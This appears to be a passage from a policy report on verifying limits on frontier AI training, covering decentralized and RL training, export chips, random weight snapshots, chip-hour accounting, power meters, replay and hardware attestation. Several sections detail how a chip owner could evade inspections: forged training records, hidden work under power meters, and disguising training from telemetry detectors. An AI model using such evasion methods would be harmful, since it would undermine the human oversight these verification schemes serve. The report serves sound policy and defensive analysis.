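| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | 0.3 points on benchmarks, in tests of the method |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Internet | About 35 percent slower than in a data center |

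The largest models in the table are the weakest evidence. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a 107-billion-parameter model, but the run lasted only 4,000 steps and was a proof of concept, as the company 0G acknowledges. Cruz describes the run in *Orion-100B* as an early one. It used 48 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, in five American data centers, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. At the 30 percent of peak speed that Cruz reports, those chips would need about 700 years to perform 10^26 operations.

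Even Covenant-72B took only about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, half a percent of the threshold. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest frontier models. The computation used in internet runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI thought these runs were unlikely to catch up this decade because their organizers could not gather enough chips.

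That forecast is not very reassuring about exported chips, since an approved operator may already have tens of thousands of them and need only a training method, and Google has published one. Distance is not much of an obstacle either. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart at more than 96 percent of the speed of a single site, though it did not use slow links.

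### What a strict cap would still achieve

The number of groups may limit a covert run more than bandwidth does. Epoch AI calculates that going from one group to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. It extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as conventional training to reach the same quality. If that pattern holds, the 20,000 H100s in the earlier example, divided into 156 groups of 128, would need about 2.7 times as much. Matching a conventional run of 10^26 operations would take them 390 days instead of 146, even if exchanges between groups took no time.

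Larger models may lose less from distributed training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which methods like DiLoCo improved with model size and sometimes beat conventional training. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) matched conventional results with eight groups on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Nobody has published a comparable test with a trillion parameters and more than a hundred groups.

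The method would also make inspections less effective. When a group drops out, the others continue, and it can rejoin later with an updated copy of the model. An operator could therefore take a building out of a forbidden run before an inspection and put it back afterward. The operator could also combine chips of different generations, so older chips that inspectors had stopped counting might still contribute.

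Ordinary developers have less reason to train this way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a training run across a dozen sites but predicts that companies will build very large single sites first. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers would spread out large runs mainly to hide them if an agreement prohibited such runs. A cap of 1 megabit per second would at least force a violator to accept a long delay or tamper with equipment that inspectors can examine. A license for a data center that only serves text could reasonably include such a cap, but should not rely on it alone.

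### Inference that does the work of training

Link limits rest on the assumption that the important part of training is the exchange of weight adjustments between groups of chips. Reinforcement learning doesn't fit that assumption, because most of the chips run inference to generate attempts at a task. They send these attempts as text to a much smaller set of chips that adjust the weights, and later receive an updated model.

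The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines for INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run on a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computation as those training the model, so inference made up 80 percent of the total. This share varies between runs and is not a measure of how a whole company divides its computing. In pretraining, by contrast, nearly all the computation goes into the training steps.

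The machines that generate attempts during reinforcement learning do not have to be powerful or close together. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run in which 14 Macs in four countries generated attempts for a model with 8.3 billion parameters, while a single B200 chip across the Atlantic updated the weights. The model's success rate on questions that required searching biomedical papers rose from 29 to 63 percent.

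A one-way fast connection would not stop this. Reinforcement learning needs text to go out and new weights to come in, which is the traffic that the cap allows for inference. An operator in Malaysia could receive an updated model every 48 hours and send back its attempts in between. Epoch AI notes that such runs usually tolerate attempts from a model only a few steps out of date, so the delay would hurt training. But the developer could make fewer and larger updates. An inspector would have to ask why the operator kept loading slightly different versions of the same model.

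Models also produce training data for other models. The service in the earlier example, with its million tokens per second, could write 1.1 trillion tokens, as much text as Covenant-72B trained on, in about 13 days. The computation would divide as follows:

generating the text: 2 × 10^12 × 1.1 × 10^12 = 2.2 × 10^24 operations

training a 72-billion-parameter model on it: 6 × 7.2 × 10^10 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

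About 82 percent of the work is inference. The training would take 10,000 H100s less than a day and a half, which is too short for most inspectors to notice, and would use far less compute than any threshold for frontier training. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that if generating data came to take up most of the compute used in training, link limits might slow training very little.

A customer can do the same through an API, without the model's weights, which is called distillation through model access. The provider can look for accounts that buy unusual amounts of text, but a customer can spread its purchases across many accounts. Over 100 days, 1,000 accounts could collect 1.1 trillion tokens at about 127 tokens per second each, roughly what three people using a chatbot at the same time would receive. The provider might still detect these accounts by their constant use or the similarity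 of their questions. The new model would usually be weaker than the original, but it would belong to the customer, and the provider could not switch it off.

Inference can also make up for some training. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem in 10 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. With 30 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 percent

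Using more computing power for inference helps most where a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or a working attack on software. A buyer with many chips can therefore get more out of an existing model without changing its weights. If the danger lies in what a model can do for its user, a limit on training addresses only part of it.

These developments weaken the policy of allowing inference abroad without making it pointless. Developers must still pretrain a strong model before reinforcement learning or repeated attempts can improve its results, and pretraining remains the stage that link limits and chip counts can slow. A government that wanted to preserve the division between inference and training would have to restrict where developers adjust the weights of large models, wherever the attempts or training data came from, and accept that foreign inference contributed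 to some of those models. If it thought the main danger was widespread use of powerful models, it would have to limit inference too, as BIS did for Chinese companies in November 2026.

### Drawing the line in the product

A government can also try to build the restriction into the chip. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its chip thresholds in October 2023. It performs at most 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's. It trains models much more slowly than an H100, but its memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second is about a fifth higher, so it can generate text for a single user faster.

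At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H20s would need about 1,955 days to perform 10^26 operations, compared with 293 days for the same number of H100s. A buyer could match the H100s' time with about 67,000 H20s. The H20 has the same fast links between chips as the H100, so nothing in its design prevents a buyer from connecting large numbers of them. Customers have used chips for purposes outside their intended product line before. O'Gara and colleagues mention some who bought many of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them for AI training, in breach of the company's terms.

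The H20 is also well suited to generating attempts for reinforcement learning. A company could generate the attempts on H20s and adjust the weights on a smaller number of faster chips, so the H20's slow arithmetic, which was supposed to limit training, would affect only part of the job. Chips that could only run inference would separate inference from training more clearly, and Scher and Thiergart list them among the technologies that governments should start developing early. But such chips could still generate attempts and training data.

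The US government began requiring a license for H20 sales to China in April 2025 and agreed that summer to grant licenses. When BIS set the terms for the faster H200 in January 2026, it limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP, so a chip with modest peak speed but exceptional inference performance could no longer qualify for the easier review.

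## Proving that no prohibited training run took place in a fleet of chips

If a license forbids frontier training but lets a company own tens of thousands of chips, someone eventually has to check whether the company complied. A single good piece of evidence can prove a breach, but proving compliance is much harder because an inspector has to show that no group of chips worked on a forbidden run at any time.

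*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into three parts. The inspector must confirm that the declared work happened as described, that the known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that the owner has no hidden chips. Even a thorough check of the declared work leaves the other two unconfirmed. For example, an owner of 40,000 H100s could hand over flawless records for 30,000 of them and use the other 10,000 to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 293 days.

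An inspector checking a single-processor Cray could compare its usage logs with the 24 hours in a day. A fleet of 40,000 chips has 960,000 chip-hours a day, spread over many customers and jobs. Researchers have proposed two ways to check a fleet this large: examining a random sample of chips for traces of a prohibited run, or accounting for so much of the fleet's time that too little remains for such a run.

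### Sampling chips for traces of a run

While a model trains, its weights sit in the chips' memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using these pieces as evidence. The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage.
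2. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the copy. The chip keeps the hash where only the firmware can write, or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
3. For every training run, the owner keeps a record of the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the whole model at regular intervals.
4. The owner reports the hashes from its chips and, for each one, the training record that explains it. At this stage the inspector sees only hashes of the records.
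5. The inspector picks chips at random from a register, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering, and compares the hashes on the chips with the owner's report.
6. A computer cluster that both sides trust re-runs parts of the matching records. If the results agree, the inspector can use the records to calculate how large each run was.

The snapshots must come at random times because the owner could otherwise swap in weights from a permitted training run just before each one. A piece of a model contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same piece. The owner fails the inspection if it cannot explain a hash.

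The trusted cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage. The owner loads the real data and weights into it, and the cluster checks that they match the hashes. The inspector learns only whether that check passed and whether the run obeyed the rules.

Shavit calculates how many chips an inspector must examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ (Tm / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

q = (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

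- s is the number of chips to examine in each period
- Tm is the length of the period in days
- T is the length of the training run in days
- p is the desired chance of catching the run
- H is the size of the run in operations
- a is the number of operations one chip can do per day
- C is the number of chips the owner has
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.

The quantity q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run. H / (a × T × C) is the smallest share of the fleet that could complete the run in time, and 1 − e^(−f × Tm) is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. With 0.1 snapshots a day and a 30-day period, that chance is 95 percent.

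Shavit's table uses those values and a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. It rates each H100 at 10^15 operations per second, slightly more than the chip's 16-bit peak. The sample sizes are for runs that last a year.

| Model | Training operations | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips owned | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips owned | Inspections a year, 10 million chips owned |
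|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

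A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish the run in a year. The larger the run, the fewer chips the inspector has to examine, because more of the fleet has to take part.

For an owner of 40,000 H100s and a run of 10^26 operations, the calculation is:

10^26 / (8.64 × 10^19 × 365) ≈ 3,171 chips, or 7.9 percent of the fleet

q = 0.079 × 0.95 ≈ 0.075

ln(0.1) / ln(0.925) ≈ 30 chips a year

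Inspecting thirty chips is a very light burden, but the guarantee is limited. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, since the owner might have stopped at the limit, so Shavit claims only to catch runs of at least 2H. To catch a run of 10^26 operations, the inspector has to set H at half that and examine about 60 chips a year. The 90 percent chance of catching a run is also the combined chance over a whole year of inspections. Each monthly inspection has only about a 17 percent chance of finding the run, so the owner might be nearly finished before anyone notices.

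Assuming that chips work at full speed makes the estimate cautious. At 40 percent of peak, a run would occupy 2.5 times as many chips and be easier to catch. But if faster 8-bit arithmetic doubles the chips' speed, half as many can do the run, and the inspector must sample about twice as many.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world's supply of chips. To catch a run of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. That would take about 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

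### How much of the scheme exists

No chipmaker has the snapshot system ready. It needs firmware that lets an outsider verify that its logs are accurate, and a tamper-resistant way to read them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that these "do not yet exist". Baker and colleagues note that some of the underlying security features, such as chips that start only approved software, are already common. In 2025, they listed the trusted cluster as something still to build.

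There is no complete register of chips either. BIS never enforced the chip counts in its January 2025 guidelines. Researchers have made the most progress on re-running training records, though mainly with small models.

Some practical problems would remain even with the right firmware. Different programs keep their weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware needs a way to locate them. Chips can also run programs such as climate models, which have no weights to save, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell these from training. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips, and the guarantee would not cover them.

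Proof is harder for a company that rents out its chips, because its customers hold the training records. The company would have to make every customer keep them, even for small jobs, since part of a model's weights does not show how large the training run was. A chip that serves a finished model would hold that model's weights, so the company would also need whoever trained the model to explain them.

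### Accounting for chip-hours

The accounting method starts with the total chip-hours the fleet could have run and subtracts those spent on verified work. Scher and Thiergart describe a data center that keeps a registry of its chips' activities and lets an inspector verify the entries, partly by re-running some jobs in a data center that both sides trust. The owner then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

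Take 40,000 H100s over 90 days, which is 86.4 million chip-hours. At 40 percent of peak speed the fleet can do:

40,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 1.23 × 10^26 operations

The share of chip-hours that the owner must account for is:

share = 1 − (size of the forbidden run / operations the fleet can do)

The owner has to account for at least 19 percent of the chip-hours to rule out a run of 10^26 operations, and 92 percent to rule out a run of 10^25. The fleet could barely complete the larger run in a quarter if it did nothing else, so a fairly small amount of verified work is enough to exclude it. The smaller run needs only 7 million chip-hours, which the owner could hide in the idle time and rounding errors of a busy fleet.

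These figures assume that the hidden run would be no faster than the owner's ordinary work. The owner could make it faster by training in 8-bit arithmetic or by tuning it to use more of the chips' peak speed. Because the inspector can't see the hidden run, a cautious inspector would assume it was as fast as possible.

| Speed of the hidden run | Fleet's capacity in 90 days | Share to account for, limit of 10^26 | Share to account for, limit of 10^25 |
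|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40 percent of peak | 1.23 × 10^26 | 19% | 92% |
| 8-bit, 40 percent of peak | 2.46 × 10^26 | 59% | 96% |
| 16-bit, full peak | 3.08 × 10^26 | 67% | 97% |
| 8-bit, full peak | 6.15 × 10^26 | 84% | 98% |

No real training run reaches full peak speed, so the requirements in the bottom rows are stricter than necessary. But the choice of speed raises the requirement for the larger run from 19 to 84 percent, so an agreement that does not specify the speed would leave the two sides to argue about every result.

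The inspector does not have to re-run all the declared work. Suppose the owner declares a use for every chip-hour but has secretly done a run of 10^25 operations at 16 bits and 40 percent of peak. About 8.1 percent of the declared chip-hours must then be false. If the inspector picks k of them at random, and re-running exposes every false one, the chance of catching the owner is:

1 − (1 − 0.081)^k

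With 36 checks, the inspector has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false declaration. If the hidden run used 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, the declarations would be false for only 4.1 percent of the hours, and the inspector would need 73 checks for the same chance. For a hidden run of 10^26 operations at 16 bits, two checks would be enough, because four-fifths of the declarations would be false.

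Each check can still take a lot of computing. One minute of a job on 10,000 chips uses 167 chip-hours, so a trusted data center with 100 similar chips would need about 100 minutes to repeat it. Scher and Thiergart call a shared data center that both governments trust "a tall order".

### Measuring the total with a power meter

The owner supplies the registry, so inspectors would like an independent measure of how much computing took place. Baker and colleagues suggest sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, which inspectors could fit to existing data centers. Every operation uses energy, so undeclared work should increase the energy use they measure.

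Kimpson and colleagues measured on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, how far an owner could cheat such a meter. The energy for one 16-bit operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending largely on the numbers in the calculation. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes less energy than multiplying numbers with many changing digits. An owner could do the declared work with little energy, let the inspector assume it took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

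The researchers express hidden work as a share of the work a chip could do at peak speed in the declared number format. With only a meter and the declared format, the inspector could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times this capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because an A100 does twice as many operations per second in 8-bit integers as in 16-bit arithmetic. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of this capacity while using no more energy than a run with no hidden work.

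The bound falls as the inspector learns or assumes more. The last column below applies the same shares to 40,000 H100s over 90 days. It is only an illustration, because the researchers tested single A100s and did not derive a bound for a whole data center.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden share of capacity | Same share of the H100 fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.6 × 10^26 operations |
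| Also the energy cost of that work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Also that hidden work uses as much energy as tested AI workloads | 0.071 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Also that the chips stay warm and loaded | 0.059 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

On these numbers, a power meter could help rule out a run of 10^26 operations in a quarter, but not one of 10^25. Even the second row holds only if the inspector knows the chips' clock speed, because a chip uses more energy per operation at a higher voltage and speed. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for observing clock speed is ready to use. Without such a method, the hidden share stays at about 1 even if the inspector re-runs the declared work.

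An inspector could also use electrical measurements to check what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a detector that learns the electrical signature of declared work and flags anything else. It worked when its reference recordings included every declared workload. But those recordings come from the monitored chip, so the owner could include prohibited training in them. When full fine-tuning made up 7 percent of the recordings, the detector stopped flagging it. An inspector can check for this kind of tampering by running a known training job and seeing whether the detector flags it.

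### Why a repeated training run gives different weights

Both schemes depend on re-running part of a job and getting the same result. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two and then the third gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,504 after rounding, so the total is 0.

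A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different models of chip add them in different orders, which produces slightly different results. These differences grow over many training steps, so two honest runs of the same code end with different weights. An inspector who insists on an exact match would reject honest owners, but allowing some difference makes it easier to cheat undetected.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested a scheme with an allowance of this kind on small models of up to about 500,000 weights. For each submitted run, a verifier re-ran ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps and compared the final weights. The verifier set the tolerance by re-running segments of its own training.

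The test included forgers who did part of the training and made up the rest of the record. An owner hiding a training run would have a similar reason to forge records, since it would have to claim that the chips used for the run were doing ordinary work.

| Share of the run that the forger made up | Forged runs that passed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 31–47% |
| 30 percent | 2–4% |
| 50 percent | 0% |

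The scheme rejected no honest runs for two of the three types of model and 4.4 percent of honest runs for the third, an image classifier. Most of the forgeries it missed escaped by chance. If a tenth of the record is false, ten randomly chosen segments will all miss the false part with a probability of about 0.9^10, or 35 percent. The researchers calculate that checking 29 segments would catch at least 95 percent of such forgeries. Statistics about the training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, did not help detect forgeries, because the forgers copied them from real training.

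The loose tolerance for the image classifier let one forgery through even though the verifier had picked a partly false segment. The first 35 of the segment's 50 steps were real, and the error from the other 15 was within the tolerance. The experiment did not include records designed to survive re-running.

Checking ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the verifier first had to train a full model to decide how much difference to allow and to build the statistical test. In total, this took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as repeating the training. That would be too expensive for a frontier model, so a government would need another way to set the tolerance.

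### Exact replay

A developer can avoid the need for a tolerance by fixing the order of every calculation. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights this way. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip, draws the same random numbers, and supplies the data in the same sequence however many chips take part. Anyone can replay a single training step on one ordinary computer and get exactly the published result. One machine could not feasibly replay the whole run, so the company invites many auditors to check different steps.

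A method like this would suit an inspector well because the trusted data center would not need the same chips as the owner, and any difference in results would mean that the record was wrong. However, the developer has to adopt the software before training starts and accept slower calculations. A government could require this in a license, but developers that compete on speed would resist, and the method has yet to work on a frontier model.

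Badash and colleagues took a different approach that doesn't require changing the owner's software. They worked out how several generations of Nvidia chips round and add numbers during matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, and reproduced this arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The results matched exactly in all 100,000 random tests, including tests in 8-bit arithmetic. The inspector only needs to know which type of chip did the original work. But the researchers have not yet built the method into a complete model, and other operations, such as the attention step in language models, need more work.

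*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) shows that there is still little evidence on false alarms. The system replays training steps against a secure reference processor and stops the run if the results differ too much. Its designers tested the settings on one new run and calculated that the chance of wrongly stopping it was practically zero. For two other groups of models, they had only the runs used to choose the settings, so they did not report a false alarm rate.

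Cryptography could in principle remove the need to re-run anything. A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. But proving a full training run is still "prohibitively expensive" for large language models, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method needs less computation and proves how well a model predicts text that an auditor chooses. Proving the operations it covered took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The proving time does not depend on the length of the training, but for the same reason the proof cannot show how many operations the training used. It also cannot show whether the owner trained other models.

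### Re-running inference

A data center that obeys a limit on training may spend most of its time answering users, so the inspector has to verify inference too. But repeating a request does not always give the same text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next word, and produced 80 different answers.

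Their own method uses the random seed, the starting number from which the computer generates its random choices. If the operator and the inspector use the same seed, the model's output can vary very little. In their tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. Where tokens differed, the inspector measured how much higher its own copy of the model scored another token, and averaged this over many tokens. The check is often three to five times as fast as the original work because the inspector already has the whole answer and can process its tokens in parallel.

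The researchers tried to detect a common shortcut, storing the weights at 4 bits each instead of 16. The smaller model can leave chip time for a hidden job. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the method identified the 4-bit model almost perfectly from 300 tokens.

The method was less reliable when the inspector and the operator used different chips. With a 30-billion-weight model and results from a mix of chips, it could no longer reliably detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. It still detected 4-bit weights, but needed up to a few thousand tokens.

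A false alarm rate of 1 percent is also too high for an inspector who makes many independent checks on one owner. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

36 checks: 1 − 0.99^36 ≈ 30 percent

73 checks: 1 − 0.99^73 ≈ 52 percent

To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1 percent over 36 checks, each check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.03 percent. The inspector could repeat any failed check with more data before accusing anyone, but the owner would have to agree in advance to hand over that data.

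### Runs shared among owners or spread over time

Suppose five companies, each with 40,000 H100s, share a run of 10^26 operations over a year. Each would need to contribute only about 634 chips. Under Shavit's scheme, an inspector who examined 30 chips a year at one company would have a 37 percent chance of finding the run, compared with 90 percent if that company had done the whole run alone. Examining 30 chips at each of the five would bring the chance back to 90 percent. Shavit therefore recommends treating all owners as one when several might be working together.

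A shared run weakens accounting more, because each company can truthfully show that its own spare chip-hours were too few for the whole run. At 16 bits and 40 percent of peak, a company has to account for 19 percent of its chip-hours in a quarter to rule out a run of 10^26 operations on its own chips. The five fleets together can do 6.15 × 10^26 operations, so they have to account for an average of 84 percent of their chip-hours to rule out a shared run. Someone has to add up the unexplained hours of all five companies. Slow links between the companies' chips would make a shared run harder, but separate accounts would still fail to rule one out.

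Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps an owner evade random sampling, because the inspector gets more chances to sample each chip. Shavit calculates that even a run 100 times as long would lower the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Spreading the work over more chips for less time raises the chance of detection.

Unexplained hours accumulate in the accounts, however. An owner that explains 19 percent of its chip-hours every quarter leaves room for nearly 10^26 operations per quarter, or four runs of that size in a year. To rule out one run spread over a whole year, the owner has to account for 80 percent of the same fleet's chip-hours. Over the four years of a typical export license, that rises to 95 percent, or 99.5 percent if the limit is 10^25 operations. An inspector could start the count afresh each quarter only with other evidence that no half-finished model had been carried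 over.

### False declarations

An owner could split one forbidden run into several legal ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before, and declare them separately. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that the inspector can reproduce from a short seed. But developers have good reasons to continue training an existing model, so the rule would have to let them do so if they include the record of the earlier training, which the inspector needs to add up the operations. If the earlier training took place at another company, that company would have to cooperate.

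A more ambitious cheat would forge a training record that leads to the weights in the snapshot. Researchers have already fooled early methods for checking training records, whose designers assumed that a forger would want to spend less than honest training costs. A company or government with a forbidden model might be willing to pay twice that cost to hide it, and would also have the true record to work from. Shavit did not have a provably secure method and left the problem open.

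One precaution is to make the owner file a hash of its settings and data before training starts. The owner cannot yet know which weights the chips will save, so it cannot prepare a false record that fits them. This does not work well for reinforcement learning, because much of the data does not exist before training. Inspectors can also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

The accounting method has a weakness that re-running cannot fix, because the declared work may be genuine but need less chip time than the owner says. Suppose an owner declares that 20,000 chips spent 90 days answering users at 10 percent of peak speed. With better software, 10,000 chips could have served the same users at 20 percent of peak, leaving the other 10,000 free for training. At 40 percent of peak, those chips could have done about 3.1 × 10^25 operations of training, and every answer the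 inspector checked would still be real.

The inspector therefore has to estimate how quickly a competent operator could have done the declared work, and count any extra time as unexplained. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the unsolved technical problems. Counting extra time as unexplained would be unpopular with honest operators, which often run their chips inefficiently because demand rises and falls during the day. Random snapshots could reveal what was in the memory of the supposedly busy chips, so the two schemes work better together than either does alone.

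### Chips missing from the register

Neither scheme can detect a run on chips that the inspector doesn't know about. In the 90-day example, about 3,250 unregistered H100s could do 10^25 operations at 40 percent of peak speed. Even if the owner accounted for every hour on its 40,000 registered chips, the inspector could not rule out a run of that size. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, about 1,600 unregistered chips would be enough.

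Inspectors can fairly easily detect whether registered chips have disappeared. If an owner has secretly sold 2,000 of its 40,000 chips, an inspector who asks to see 60 at random has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is gone. The owner might say that a missing chip broke down, so the owner would have to keep failed chips as proof.

Chips that never entered the register are a bigger problem. Shavit wanted to start the register at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen in the world could make chips with small enough features. Each company that handled a chip would be responsible for it until the company recorded the next owner. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by then, many without the necessary security features. Smuggled chips and chips from factories outside the system would add to the total. Inspectors can hope to rule out only training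 runs too large for all these chips combined.

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips in data centers and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could start doing this immediately if owners let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, since an owner could spread a training run over many small sites.

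For hidden sites, Baker and colleagues also suggest interviewing employees, protecting whistleblowers and doing ordinary intelligence work. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. A hidden cluster of 3,000 chips might need only a small staff.

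## Hardware metering and attestation that keep customers' data private

An inspector who re-runs a company's recorded training needs its code, data and weights, even if a trusted computer keeps them secret. A chip that measured its own work could remove that need by reporting only whether the owner had met the license condition. Current AI chips have some of the necessary features. They can sign statements about their identity and software, called attestations, and they have counters that measure how heavily they are used.

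### What an AI chip can attest

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how attestation works on Nvidia's H100. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
2. When the chip starts, permanent built-in code checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware before loading it. The chip combines its secret key with hashes of the firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key.
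3. An outside verifier sends the chip a random number, which prevents the owner from answering with an old report.
4. The chip returns a report with 64 records, including hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from that key back to Nvidia, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
6. The verifier downloads the expected hashes from Nvidia and compares them with the report.

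According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the verifier assumes the chip is in an expected state if everything matches. The verifier has to trust Nvidia, which issues the certificates and supplies the expected hashes.

Attestation is part of what Nvidia calls confidential computing. The chip works with an Intel or AMD processor to create an enclave, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor adds its own signed hash of the software the customer loads at startup, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A verifier can therefore confirm that a genuine chip is running known firmware and that a known program started on it.

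That is still far from proving compliance with a limit on training. A customer could load the same general-purpose AI software to train a model or to answer questions, and the attestation reports for the two jobs could be identical. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation also doesn't establish where the machine is. An owner can also run a forbidden job with the enclave switched off, or on chips from which nobody has requested a report.

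Enclaves now cover more chips, which matters because frontier training needs thousands. The H100's original enclave held one chip, and a later version covers eight chips and the four switches that connect them. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips work in protected groups of up to eight, at up to 98 percent of their normal speed for inference. The Vera Rubin system, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, protects a whole rack of 72 chips, according to VentureBeat. For a training run on 10,000 chips, a verifier would still have to combine reports from 139 of those racks.

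### What a meter can measure

Showing how an owner used a chip requires a meter that records the chip's work as it runs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists counters that could record arithmetic operations, memory access and traffic between chips. Nvidia's management library already reads nine simpler signals on every recent Nvidia chip: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is occupied, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the server.

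One way to tell training from inference is to compare arithmetic with memory traffic. If a model has N weights of 2 bytes each and the chip processes B tokens together, then, ignoring other memory traffic:

operations per byte read = (2 × N × B) / (2 × N) = B

A chip that writes answers for 64 users at once performs about 64 operations for each byte it reads from memory. A training step may process thousands of tokens at once, so its ratio of operations to bytes is far higher. But a chip also processes thousands of tokens at once when it reads a long document a user has submitted, so a high ratio doesn't prove that the chip is training a model.

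The weight update is a better sign of training, because ordinary inference has no such step. The update moves a lot of data to and from memory but does little arithmetic, so the chip's power use briefly drops.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that uses only Nvidia's nine signals, read once a second. In tests on 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work across nine chip models, the detector distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It was more than 99 percent accurate on types of chip it had not seen before.

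The detector misclassified other work as training about 3 percent of the time. At that rate, checking every 30-second window on 40,000 chips that did no training would produce about 3.5 million false alarms a day. A regulator would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for large groups of chips that appeared to be training for days, which is how a frontier run would look anyway.

### When the owner disguises the work

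Rahman and Tajdari also tried 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with inference, slowing the chip down, or imitating cryptocurrency mining. After each round, they retrained the detector on the disguises that had worked. The final version caught an average of about 92 percent of training hidden by kinds of disguise that were not in the detector's own training data.

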